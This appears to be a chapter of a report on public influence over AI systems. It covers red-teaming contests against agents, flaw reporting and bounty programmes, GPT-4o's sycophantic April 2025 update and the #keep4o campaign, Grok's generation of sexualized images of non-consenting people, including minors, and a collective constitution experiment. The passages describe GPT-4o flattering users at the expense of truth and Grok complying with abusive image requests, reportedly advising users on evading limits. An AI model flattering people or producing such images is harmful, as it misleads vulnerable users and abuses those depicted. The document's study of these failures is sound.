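| Published March 2026 | 464 | 272,000 | $40,000 |

The last two contests both offered about $86 per participant, so the drop from 2,000 people to 464 isn't good evidence that people lost interest. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, nevertheless said in October 2026 that fewer people are now both able and willing to test the most advanced models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). In 2024 a participant only had to talk a chatbot into saying something forbidden, and the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because the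 tester has to understand its tools and set up the material it will read. About 15,000 people remain in the Arena's online community, but Fredrikson said that without a lot of work by the company "it definitely would be shrinking".

Even among participants, a few people do most of the testing. In the contest published in March 2026, the 50 most active people, about 11% of participants, accounted for roughly 88% of the activity. Dziemian and colleagues also identified five families of attack that worked across several scenarios and models with little change. In four of the five, a single person had contributed every example.

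A contest on another platform had a similar pattern. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day event that the bounty company HackerOne ran with Hack The Box, a security training site, in September 2025. Of the 504 people who registered, 287 never solved a challenge. Nearly all of the other 217 solved the easiest one, about a third solved the hardest, and 72 completed all 11. Bozdemir and colleagues describe a small skilled group and many less experienced players.

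For the hardest faults, then, a crowd of 464 may be worth little more than its 50 most active members. Gray Swan already invites its best performers to work on commercial tests, and it runs private contests for vetted people who sign confidentiality agreements. Open entry is still useful for discovering who is good at this, because nobody looking for security experts in 2024 would have thought to recruit lawyers in Melbourne. The redesigned Arena has beginners' challenges and training certificates for the same reason. It relaunched in October 2026 with a $300,000 contest sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the AI company Reflection AI.

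### Reporting a flaw outside a contest

Contest entrants have permission to attack the systems they test, but a researcher who finds a flaw in a live product may not have it. Longpre and Appel explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that companies' terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and that a broad reading of those terms could cover ordinary safety research. Many researchers therefore keep quiet about what they find. Others tell only one developer, although the same flaw often affects other companies' models.

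Longpre and Appel summarize a 2025 proposal by 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security, social science and policy. The specialists want researchers to use a standard flaw report that identifies the system, describes how to reproduce the flaw and names the policy it violates. If the flaw is in a model's answers, the report should include a measure of how often the bad answer appears. Developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules, a promise known as a safe harbour. They would also pay bounties for both safety problems and security holes, and replace the bare email address many companies offer with a proper reporting system. A new coordination centre would pass each report to every organization the flaw affects.

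By late 2026, company practice matched only parts of this proposal. Gray Swan's contests do some of the coordination centre's job, since several developers and two governments receive results from one event, but they cover one type of flaw at a time. OpenAI pays extra for well-documented reports, which fits the idea of a standard of evidence, but its large increase in rewards in November 2026 was for security vulnerabilities in its software. A bounty gives less protection than a safe harbour, because a company that pays for some findings hasn't promised not to sue over others. Developers agree access with the assessors they invite, but that doesn't help an outsider who comes across a problem.

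Companies also disagree about what counts as a flaw. GitHub, which hosts software projects and offers AI coding tools, told researchers in 2026 that it generally won't treat prompt injection as a vulnerability if the user chose to give the AI tool the content containing it. GitHub considers the user responsible for the result because the user decided to trust the content. It still wants reports of attacks that get past one of its security controls. Gray Swan's sponsors, however, were paying people to find much the same thing that GitHub generally excludes. GitHub's position is reasonable when someone runs a program from an unknown source, but it is weaker for agents, because users often can't inspect everything an agent reads. The March 2026 results also include thousands of attacks that left no sign in the agent's reply.

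### When a report costs almost nothing to write

Bounty programmes for ordinary software are much older than those for AI behaviour, and in 2026 several had trouble because AI tools had made it easy to produce reports that look like a security expert's work. GitHub saw a sharp increase in submissions that described theoretical attacks or lacked a working demonstration, and it noted that some other programmes had shut down. It said it welcomed AI-assisted research as long as a person had checked the finding before submitting it.

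GitHub (2026) then announced that from 27 July it would pay fixed rewards, with much higher ones for researchers in a permanent invitation-only tier.

| Severity of flaw | Open to anyone | Invitation only |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), GitHub's public bounty rates were at least 50% lower than before at every level. Newcomers can submit only up to four reports until they have built a record of good ones. To earn an invitation to the VIP tier, a researcher needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low.

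Google went further and, on 1 October 2026, stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the bounty programme for its open-source software, which includes the programming language Go. It had warned in March about a surge of AI-generated reports, some describing bugs that didn't exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had seen a large rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google has directed researchers to its other bounty programmes, including one that pays for security improvements to its open-source code, and has promised an update in early 2027.

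Neither company's explanation includes the number of reports or the exact share that were valid, so it is hard to judge how bad the problem became. But the time spent per real flaw could grow quickly as the valid share fell. If checking a report takes an hour, reviewers spend five hours for each real flaw when one report in five is valid, and fifty hours when one in fifty is, while real flaws wait in the queue.

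The incentives for submitters have also changed. It pays to submit a report whenever the reward multiplied by the chance of winning it exceeds the cost of writing the report. If a machine-written report costs $1 and the reward is $20,000, the report is worth sending if its chance of winning is better than 1 in 20,000. Cutting the reward to $10,000 raises the break-even chance only to 1 in 10,000, which would deter almost nobody. If the programme also requires a working demonstration that costs $200 to produce, the break-even chance at $10,000 rises to about 1 in 50. On this reasoning, GitHub's demand for proof and its limit on newcomers should reduce the number of bad reports much more than its lower payments. The limit works only if people can't easily open new accounts.

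OpenAI raised its rewards while GitHub was lowering its public ones. In *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that the midpoints of OpenAI's reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. The $172,000 maximum requires an exceptional critical finding and several bonuses. One bonus multiplies the payment for a high-quality report, and another grows with a researcher's standing in a five-tier loyalty scheme. OpenAI's engineers also use its models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and to test fixes, so they may be able to handle a flood of reports more easily than the volunteers who maintain much open-source software.

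GitHub and OpenAI both favour people with a record of good work. This has a drawback if the earlier study by Maillart and colleagues is right that each researcher runs out of new finds in a given programme and that newcomers are a better source of them. GitHub says its public programme should remain a way in for newcomers, but they now do the same work for about a quarter to a third of the pay and get slower responses than researchers in the invited tier.

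Reports about how an AI model behaves would be harder to sort than reports of software bugs. A reviewer can usually confirm a bug by following the steps once, but a model may respond differently each time. When Gray Swan re-ran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If an attack works half the time, a reviewer who tries it once has a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting it. Five tries would reduce that to about 3%, but take five times the effort. The standard report that Longpre and Appel describe would help, because it includes how often the failure occurs. But a language model can fill in that report too, so the recipient would still have to test the claim. Developers could automate much of this testing, as the Arena does, when the failure is clearly defined. They would still need people to judge a report that a chatbot gives subtly bad mental health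 advice.

### When word gets out before the fix

A slow queue is also harmful because a flaw can become public while its report waits. Suppose researchers privately report a critical flaw in software that most websites use, and word leaks before the fix is out. Website operators would have to decide at short notice whether to stay online and risk an attack or shut down until they could install the fix. Even if no attack came, users would lose access to any site that closed as a precaution.

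A leak poses a different risk for AI models than for website software, because the developer of a hosted chatbot can fix it for every user at once, whereas each website's operator would have to install the fix separately. Open-weight models are closer to website software, because the developer can't alter copies that people have already downloaded. An attack may also work on models from companies that have never heard of it. In Gray Swan's re-tests, the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, so publishing them would have exposed every developer in the contest. Gray Swan released only 95 attacks, all against one open-weight model, and none of them had worked on any closed model. Outside researchers can try their own attacks with its test software, but they have to ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark.

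## GPT-4o: user ratings, user complaints and the campaign to keep the model

Most people who influence a chatbot are ordinary users, not contest entrants or bug hunters looking for faults. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. Users' ratings of its answers helped make the model worse, and their complaints got a bad update withdrawn within days. They later campaigned to keep the model, which succeeded once but then failed.

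### How approval became a training signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates its chat models. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers. The model then writes its own answers, reward signals score each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety, whether users like the answer, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave.

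In the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's good.

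OpenAI didn't say how much weight it gave each signal, but a made-up example shows how a small change might matter. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs count for 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.74. If they count for 30%, the flattering answer scores higher by the same margin, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though the main signal still rates the candid answer higher.

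Collecting more ratings wouldn't have solved this. As with the jury theorem, people who share a bias tend to make the same errors, so a larger sample only measures their preference for flattery more precisely.

### The trial users liked it

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

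The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH too and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team set up a discussion channel about the sycophancy. OpenAI says its expert testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, though some felt the model was "slightly off". If the employees are right, OpenAI overrode a specific warning rather than a vague one. By both accounts, the company launched because the trial users had liked the model. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

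The finding that people came back more often deserved particular suspicion. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, but it does make a higher return rate poor evidence that a version is good for people.

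### Five days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the instructions that the model receives in every conversation, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

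A thumbs-up rates one answer in one conversation, and someone whose business plan gets called brilliant can't tell from that conversation that everyone else's plan gets called brilliant too. Once people complained publicly and posted the answers they had received, the pattern that the ratings had hidden was easy to see. Some users had also tested the chatbot with ideas they knew were bad, and anyone could repeat the test. Their posts were close to informal flaw reports, whereas a rating includes no reason or evidence.

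User complaints led OpenAI to reverse a sudden change in GPT-4o, but they didn't remove the flattery that was already there. The version OpenAI restored, called GG internally, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding.

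The people in most danger were also unlikely to complain. In March, Altman and other leaders had received emails from happy users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. Bereaved families have since sued OpenAI.

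### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In two statements after the rollback, OpenAI promised to change how it tests and releases models, but its record since then is mixed. The first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback.

| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launch | OpenAI sped up work on these tests |
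| Offer several default personalities | Users could choose one by late 2025 |
| Block launches over bad behaviour, even if user metrics look good | No clear public record of a blocked launch |
| Let volunteers try some models before release | No clear public record of the planned "alpha" phase |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain known limitations | Uneven |

Despite the last promise, users were surprised again. According to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, OpenAI announced in early September 2025 that it might send sensitive conversations to a different model from the one the user had chosen. Later that month, after users noticed the switches, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that they could happen mid-chat.

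The evidence of improvement is better for the next default model, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It was less validating, and Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The April complaints probably contributed to the improvement, but reports of users in crisis had also put pressure on OpenAI, and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways.

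Commercial pressure soon worked against the safer chatbot. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One goal was to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Daily return had been one of the measures that made HH look successful.

### Users get the model back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes some users who had lost a tool their work depended on and others who felt they had lost a companion. By that Sunday Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it for paying users. He also admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on "was a mistake".

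*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 13% of the posts expressed dependence on the model as a tool, mainly for work, 27% expressed emotional attachment, and 6.3% expressed both. Some users treated the model as a named individual, and one wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui".

The posts came from only 381 accounts, and the ten most active wrote 28% of them, so the percentages describe the posts, not how many users felt that way. Lai covered only English posts from nine days on one platform. The line between two of the categories is somewhat unclear, because the codebook lists one-sided emotional bonding under dependence on the tool, while the main text treats it as attachment.

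Other evidence suggests the attachment wasn't confined to English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning after losing a model that felt like a friend, and Free Press Journal reported that users in China were organizing and grieving too. Wu collected 61,846 posts in several languages from August 2025 to March 2026. #Keep4o Community's *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (2026), which the campaign sent to OpenAI, gives figures for a set of posts of the same size and period. Of the posts with a clear theme, 44% were about the company's power and its decisions about the model, and 38% were about the model's value and the experience of using it. This larger collection is also limited to one hashtag, and Wu used an AI model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts.

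Lai found that 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing a choice used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The figure rose to 51.6% among posts with strongly coercive words such as "forced", but there were only 31 of those. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) cites this as proof that the uprising was "mathematically predictable". Lai claimed only an association between kinds of wording, which can't show what causes someone to join a protest.

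### Retirement despite the petitions

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2. It also said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and let people adjust the chatbot's warmth.

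Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put the number at about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries had written of hundreds of millions of daily users, which would make it several times larger. The campaign objected that most ChatGPT users had free accounts and couldn't choose GPT-4o. This is a fair criticism of using the percentage to measure demand. If, for example, 5% of users had been able to choose the model, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice, which is still a small minority.

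A petition to keep GPT-4o had 21,900 signatures shortly after the model was retired, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* OpenAI retired the model despite the petition, giving users 15 days' notice. The campaign says that Altman had stated in October 2025 that there were no plans to retire the model and had promised plenty of notice.

The August protest probably succeeded because it was part of a wider backlash against GPT-5 and because OpenAI could easily restore a model it had just removed. By February most users had moved to other models, and OpenAI could cite the new warmth controls as its response to the earlier complaints. The campaigners could cancel their subscriptions, but they had no formal role in the decision.

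*The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a supporter's post on Google's developer forum, reports that #Keep4o appeared in the written submissions to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations convened in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The post summarizes the submission's complaint that AI policy favours people with credentials and institutional backing over those whom decisions directly affect. The UN received 1,532 unique submissions, which it says helped inform the agenda and discussions. The Dialogue had no power over OpenAI's products.

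### Whose loss counts

OpenAI's decision changed the campaigners' lives, so they were an affected group even if the model had won them over with flattery. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some were losing a support system and could grieve as they would for a friend. Johnson also thought that people who are socially isolated or neurodivergent could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. If the attachment was unhealthy, that is a reason to end it carefully, because suddenly withdrawing the model can hurt someone who has become dependent on it.

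This supports users' claim to proper notice and help with the transition. Platformer argued that people should get at least several months to move to another model, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a similar arrangement for organizations, in which business and education customers can switch on selected older models for a limited period, although GPT-4o is no longer among them. The campaign proposed a paid tier with an unchanging copy of GPT-4o and a daily usage limit, which would answer some of the objections about cost but not those about safety.

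As evidence of safety, testimony from satisfied users has the same weakness as a thumbs-up rating. The campaign's press release quotes someone who reported that their irritable bowel syndrome disappeared after two weeks with GPT-4o. It also cites a survey in which 47% of people who used the model as an accessibility aid said their therapists viewed this positively. Some of these people may well have benefited, but a campaign's survey is likely to attract the people who valued the model most and miss those it harmed.

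*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the claim that newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman ran GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini through 14 scripted conversations, five times each, and had an AI judge score each of the 2,100 responses out of 10. Empathy was almost the same for GPT-4o (8.73) and GPT-5-mini (8.83). Crisis detection improved from 8.41 to 9.20, while advice safety fell from 9.70 to 9.28. In a conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 on crisis detection in the early turns, whereas GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

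Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety for a loss of empathy, but their data don't support so strong a conclusion. The empathy scores are bunched near the top of the scale, so the test may have missed differences that people could feel. The test also used GPT-5-mini rather than GPT-5.2, the model that users were being moved to. Wu notes that OpenAI never published a fixed copy of the later GPT-4o that people used in ChatGPT, so the version tested may not have been the one they missed. The campaigners could be right that the new models felt colder. The crisis results matter more for safety, and contented adult users would have had little chance of noticing the problem because it appeared in conversations quite unlike their own.

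Releasing GPT-4o's weights, as the campaign demanded, would also create a safety problem, because OpenAI couldn't redirect conversations about suicide to a safer model when people ran their own copies.

Developers can still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, but that access will end on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). The campaigners have gradually asked for less, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). They first asked OpenAI to restore the model, then to release its weights, and some now ask only that it not delete them. OpenAI could keep the weights without exposing anyone to the model. Anthropic promised in November 2025 not to delete the weights of its own publicly released models, but as of October 2026 OpenAI had not responded to the campaigners' request.

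## Grok's image tool: public outcry and the regulators' response

In December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI let every user of the social network X generate and edit pictures with its chatbot, Grok. Users found that they could reply to a stranger's photo, ask Grok to put the person in a bikini or transparent clothes, and have it post the result publicly. Grok had received hundreds of these requests by 30 December, according to The Quint, an Indian news site. Some of the people depicted were children.

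Complaints from users who disliked its answers got a GPT-4o update withdrawn within days. Grok's users, however, were getting the pictures they had asked for, and the people harmed were those in the pictures. The users would probably have rated the results well if xAI had asked them.

### Who raised the alarm

Some people found altered pictures of themselves soon after posting a photo. In a class action described by KQED, a plaintiff known as Ohio Doe says that she posted a photo on 1 January and that Grok publicly posted at least six altered versions over the next two days. A New Jersey man posted a photo on 4 January and found two altered versions the next day. Both reported the images to X.

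Other victims had no way of knowing that someone had made sexual images of them. Another plaintiff in the same case, who isn't alleged to use X, learned in late February that police had arrested her father. She alleges that he had used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a minor. Nobody shared those images on X, so other users couldn't have reported them.

Journalists publicized individual cases and later tested X's fixes. Indicator reported that Grok had accepted a request to add a swastika bikini to a photo of a Holocaust survivor. Independent researchers estimated how common such images were. Only officials could demand answers, threaten fines or block the service. India's technology ministry, for example, ordered X to remove unlawful content and review Grok's technology and governance, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

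### Measuring the problem

AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, published its first figures on 5 January. For *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), it collected 20,000 images that Grok had posted on X between 25 December and 1 January at the request of about 8,500 users. It didn't filter them by content. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model then recorded whether each image showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, and whether the person was in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini.

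By this method, 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those presented as women. In 2% of the images, someone appeared to be 18 or younger. Only 6% showed recognizable public figures, so most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

The main weakness is that AI Forensics didn't measure consent. A picture of an invented woman in a bikini would count towards the 53%, as would one that a user requested of herself. A separate collection of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok suggests that consent was often missing. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person calling on Grok hadn't written the original post. But these figures cover all requests, including ordinary questions, not just the requests for images, which made up about a quarter or more of the posts.

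The automatic labels are another weak point. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found similar proportions. A random check of that size has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to confirm that roughly half the images showed minimal attire, but not to confirm the age figure, because only about two of the 100 images would probably show someone that young.

The 2%, about 400 images, includes 18-year-olds, who are adults, and children in ordinary clothes. Bouchaud looked through these images and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the whole sample. The true number could be higher, because the report describes no search for children whom Gemini had mistaken for adults.

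AI Forensics reported shares of a sample, so its figures don't show how many such images Grok made. The campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children, an average that AFP put at 190 images a minute. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, had found about one a minute on 31 December. The two counts are hard to compare because Copyleaks counted images it judged non-consensual in the stream it was observing, while CCDH estimated a total for all sexualized images, whether or not the person had consented.

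The shares are closer. Children made up about 0.8% of CCDH's sexualized images, and Bouchaud's 30 images were about 0.3% of those showing minimal attire. These shares agree reasonably well, given the different definitions and the small number of cases. CIR's *Grok’d* looked at 1,625 requests for abusive images and found that 72% concerned women, nearly all of them sexualized. This is useful evidence about who the targets were, but not about how common abuse was, because CIR had selected only abusive requests.

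Later reports exaggerated some of these findings. The Independent's *‘Abusive’ AI undressing trend is taking over X* (2026) described people in "minimal attire" as people "with their clothes digitally removed". An AI-written summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) called all 3 million images non-consensual, although AFP noted that CCDH hadn't said how many were. The original figures were already alarming, and exaggerated ones are easier for a company to dispute.

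### Two weeks in January

Pressure on X came from several directions at once:

- **5 January:** Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users.
- **First half of January:** Indonesia and Malaysia announced temporary bans, and X limited some of Grok's image features to paying users, as OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) recounts.
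- **12 January:** Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X.
- **14 January:** California's attorney general began investigating xAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026).
- **Around 14 January:** X announced that it would stop users from creating images of people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in places where this was illegal. Ofcom welcomed X's new measures on 15 January but kept its case open.

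Limiting access to paying users was a weak safeguard. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that a paywall changes who can request an edit but doesn't determine which edits the tool allows.

AI Forensics sampled Grok's public images again on 13 and 14 January. Its *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%. A paywall alone would reduce the number of images but not necessarily the share that were sexualized, so X had probably also changed what Grok would generate, though paying users may have asked for different things. This is a rare case in which the same outside group measured a problem before and after a company responded.

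The improvement was mostly limited to what was visible on X. Grok's own website and app could still generate far more explicit images, including full nudity, according to AI Forensics, which had investigated them with Wired. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding sexual images of people it suspected were minors, and it referred these cases to French regulators and a French reporting organization. About a week after X's announcement, The New York Times (2026) found that Grok on X largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

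X was also slower to remove existing images. Almost 30% of the images of children that CCDH had found were still on X a week or more after someone flagged them, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). Some remained available at separate web addresses after X removed the post.

### Where the legal cases stand

Ofcom's investigation was still open at its latest update, on 14 October 2026. Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It has set aside the duties that specifically protect children from harmful content, without making findings on them.

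Ofcom did this after X fixed a gap in its age checks that had let some accounts reach pornography without proving their users were adults. X closed the gap when Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom said the problem wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok. Nine months into the case, Ofcom hadn't issued a provisional notice, the step at which it would tell X that it had reasonable grounds to believe X had broken the law. It promised another update by the end of the year. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

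The European Commission opened its case in late January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The case was still undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) argued in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X should have identified the danger itself. X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them. In one, it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle wants the Commission to rule that a platform must include in its risk assessments any service it has built into its own product.

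France is pursuing a criminal case that covers sexual deepfakes and several other alleged offences. Police searched X's Paris offices in February, and Musk didn't appear for questioning in April. In May the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) asked investigating judges to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. According to Fortune (2026), Musk welcomed a report that US justice officials had refused to help the French investigators.

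In the United States, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI in January demanding that it stop Grok from making such images and remove those that remained. People depicted in the images, including three teenagers in Tennessee, then filed lawsuits, as did the city of Baltimore. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns both X and xAI, under their consumer protection laws. They allege that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also argues that releasing Grok without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful. The states want financial penalties, the return of illegal profits and court orders to stop these practices.

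SpaceX replied that users deliberately broke its terms and worked around its safeguards, and that it "acted promptly" to tighten them (quoted in Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). In July xAI sued a user it accused of making child abuse images with Grok. It also sends tips about such material to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children. But the clearinghouse found more than 90% of those tips unusable because they lacked key information, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*.

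### How much the outcry achieved

The outcry probably worked quickly. X restricted the feature within about two weeks of the trend taking off, and a later sample showed a large fall in the kind of image people had complained about. None of the major legal cases had reached a decision by then, and the British, European and new state cases still hadn't by late 2026. Without the outcry, Grok might have kept posting these images on X for most of the year.

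Two weeks was still a long time, because Grok was producing about 270,000 sexualized images a day by CCDH's estimate. OpenAI had acted faster over GPT-4o, without a regulator setting a deadline.

The companies' incentives may explain the difference. OpenAI's users disliked the update, whereas Musk publicly praised a rise in X's user growth while the images were spreading. Virginia alleges that Musk's companies saw weak safeguards as a way to attract users. French prosecutors suspect that someone deliberately created the controversy to raise the companies' value. Neither allegation has been proved, but if attention was bringing in users, criticism alone gave X little commercial reason to stop. The national bans and Ofcom's deadline may therefore have mattered more than the complaints that prompted them, but the events came too close together to separate their effects.

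The case for calling it a partial fix is stronger. Virginia and Oregon allege that Grok can still produce non-consensual sexual images and that it advises users on getting around its limits. Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results when they tested it shortly before suing. This evidence is weaker than a repeat of AI Forensics' sampling would be, but it is consistent with what journalists and researchers found in January.

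People could see and count the images on X because Grok posted them publicly. Images made privately in the app didn't attract the same attention, though they could be more explicit. Michigan Public (2026) reports on another class action, in which a girl's stepfather allegedly traded sexual images of her online. According to the plaintiffs' lawyer, police told her that he used Grok because it was more responsive to his requests than other AI models. The public can't scrutinize that kind of use until someone finds the images, after the harm has been done.

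New laws may do more, though not all of them resulted from the outcry. The US Take It Down Act dates from 2025, and its requirement to remove intimate images on request took effect in May 2026. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a study of deepfakes of members of the European Parliament, gives the removal deadline as 48 hours in the US and UK and reports that the EU has none. The study also found that most of the harm is on small sites, often based offshore, that are not subject to the EU's strictest duties.

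Removal rules still depend on victims finding the images and reporting them. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in early December 2026, targets the tools themselves, so it could protect people who never learn that someone has altered their photo. Vergnolle doubts that adding rules is better than enforcing the existing ones.

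## Asking the public how AI models should behave

Users of GPT-4o and Grok reacted to products that companies had already released. A developer can also ask people in advance how its model should behave and use their answers in its behaviour guidelines, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. A thumbs-up records only whether someone liked one response, whereas people voting on a general rule have to consider more than that. But the developer still chooses whom to ask, what to ask and what to do with the answers.

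### From votes to a constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, tried the whole process on an experimental model. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe six steps:

1. **Recruitment.** A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to represent the population by age, gender, income and region. Its tools couldn't match people by race. Participants also had to have some familiarity with generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced off-topic statements.
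2. **Voting.** On Polis, an online discussion platform, participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. **Moderation.** The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicates, hateful or nonsensical. It also removed those that a constitution couldn't put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". That left 275.
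4. **Selection.** The researchers ranked the statements by agreement across opinion groups and kept enough of them to cover 95 ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.
5. **Translation.** They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
6. **Training.** A grader model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle. Anthropic used these choices to train the chatbot to give answers of the preferred kind.

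The selection step used group-aware consensus. Polis sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, and a statement's score was the share of group A that agreed with it multiplied by the share of group B that did. A statement with 90% support in both groups scores 0.81, while one with 98% in one group and 60% in the other scores 0.59, even though 79% of all participants agree with it if the groups are the same size. The cut-off was about 0.72, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each.

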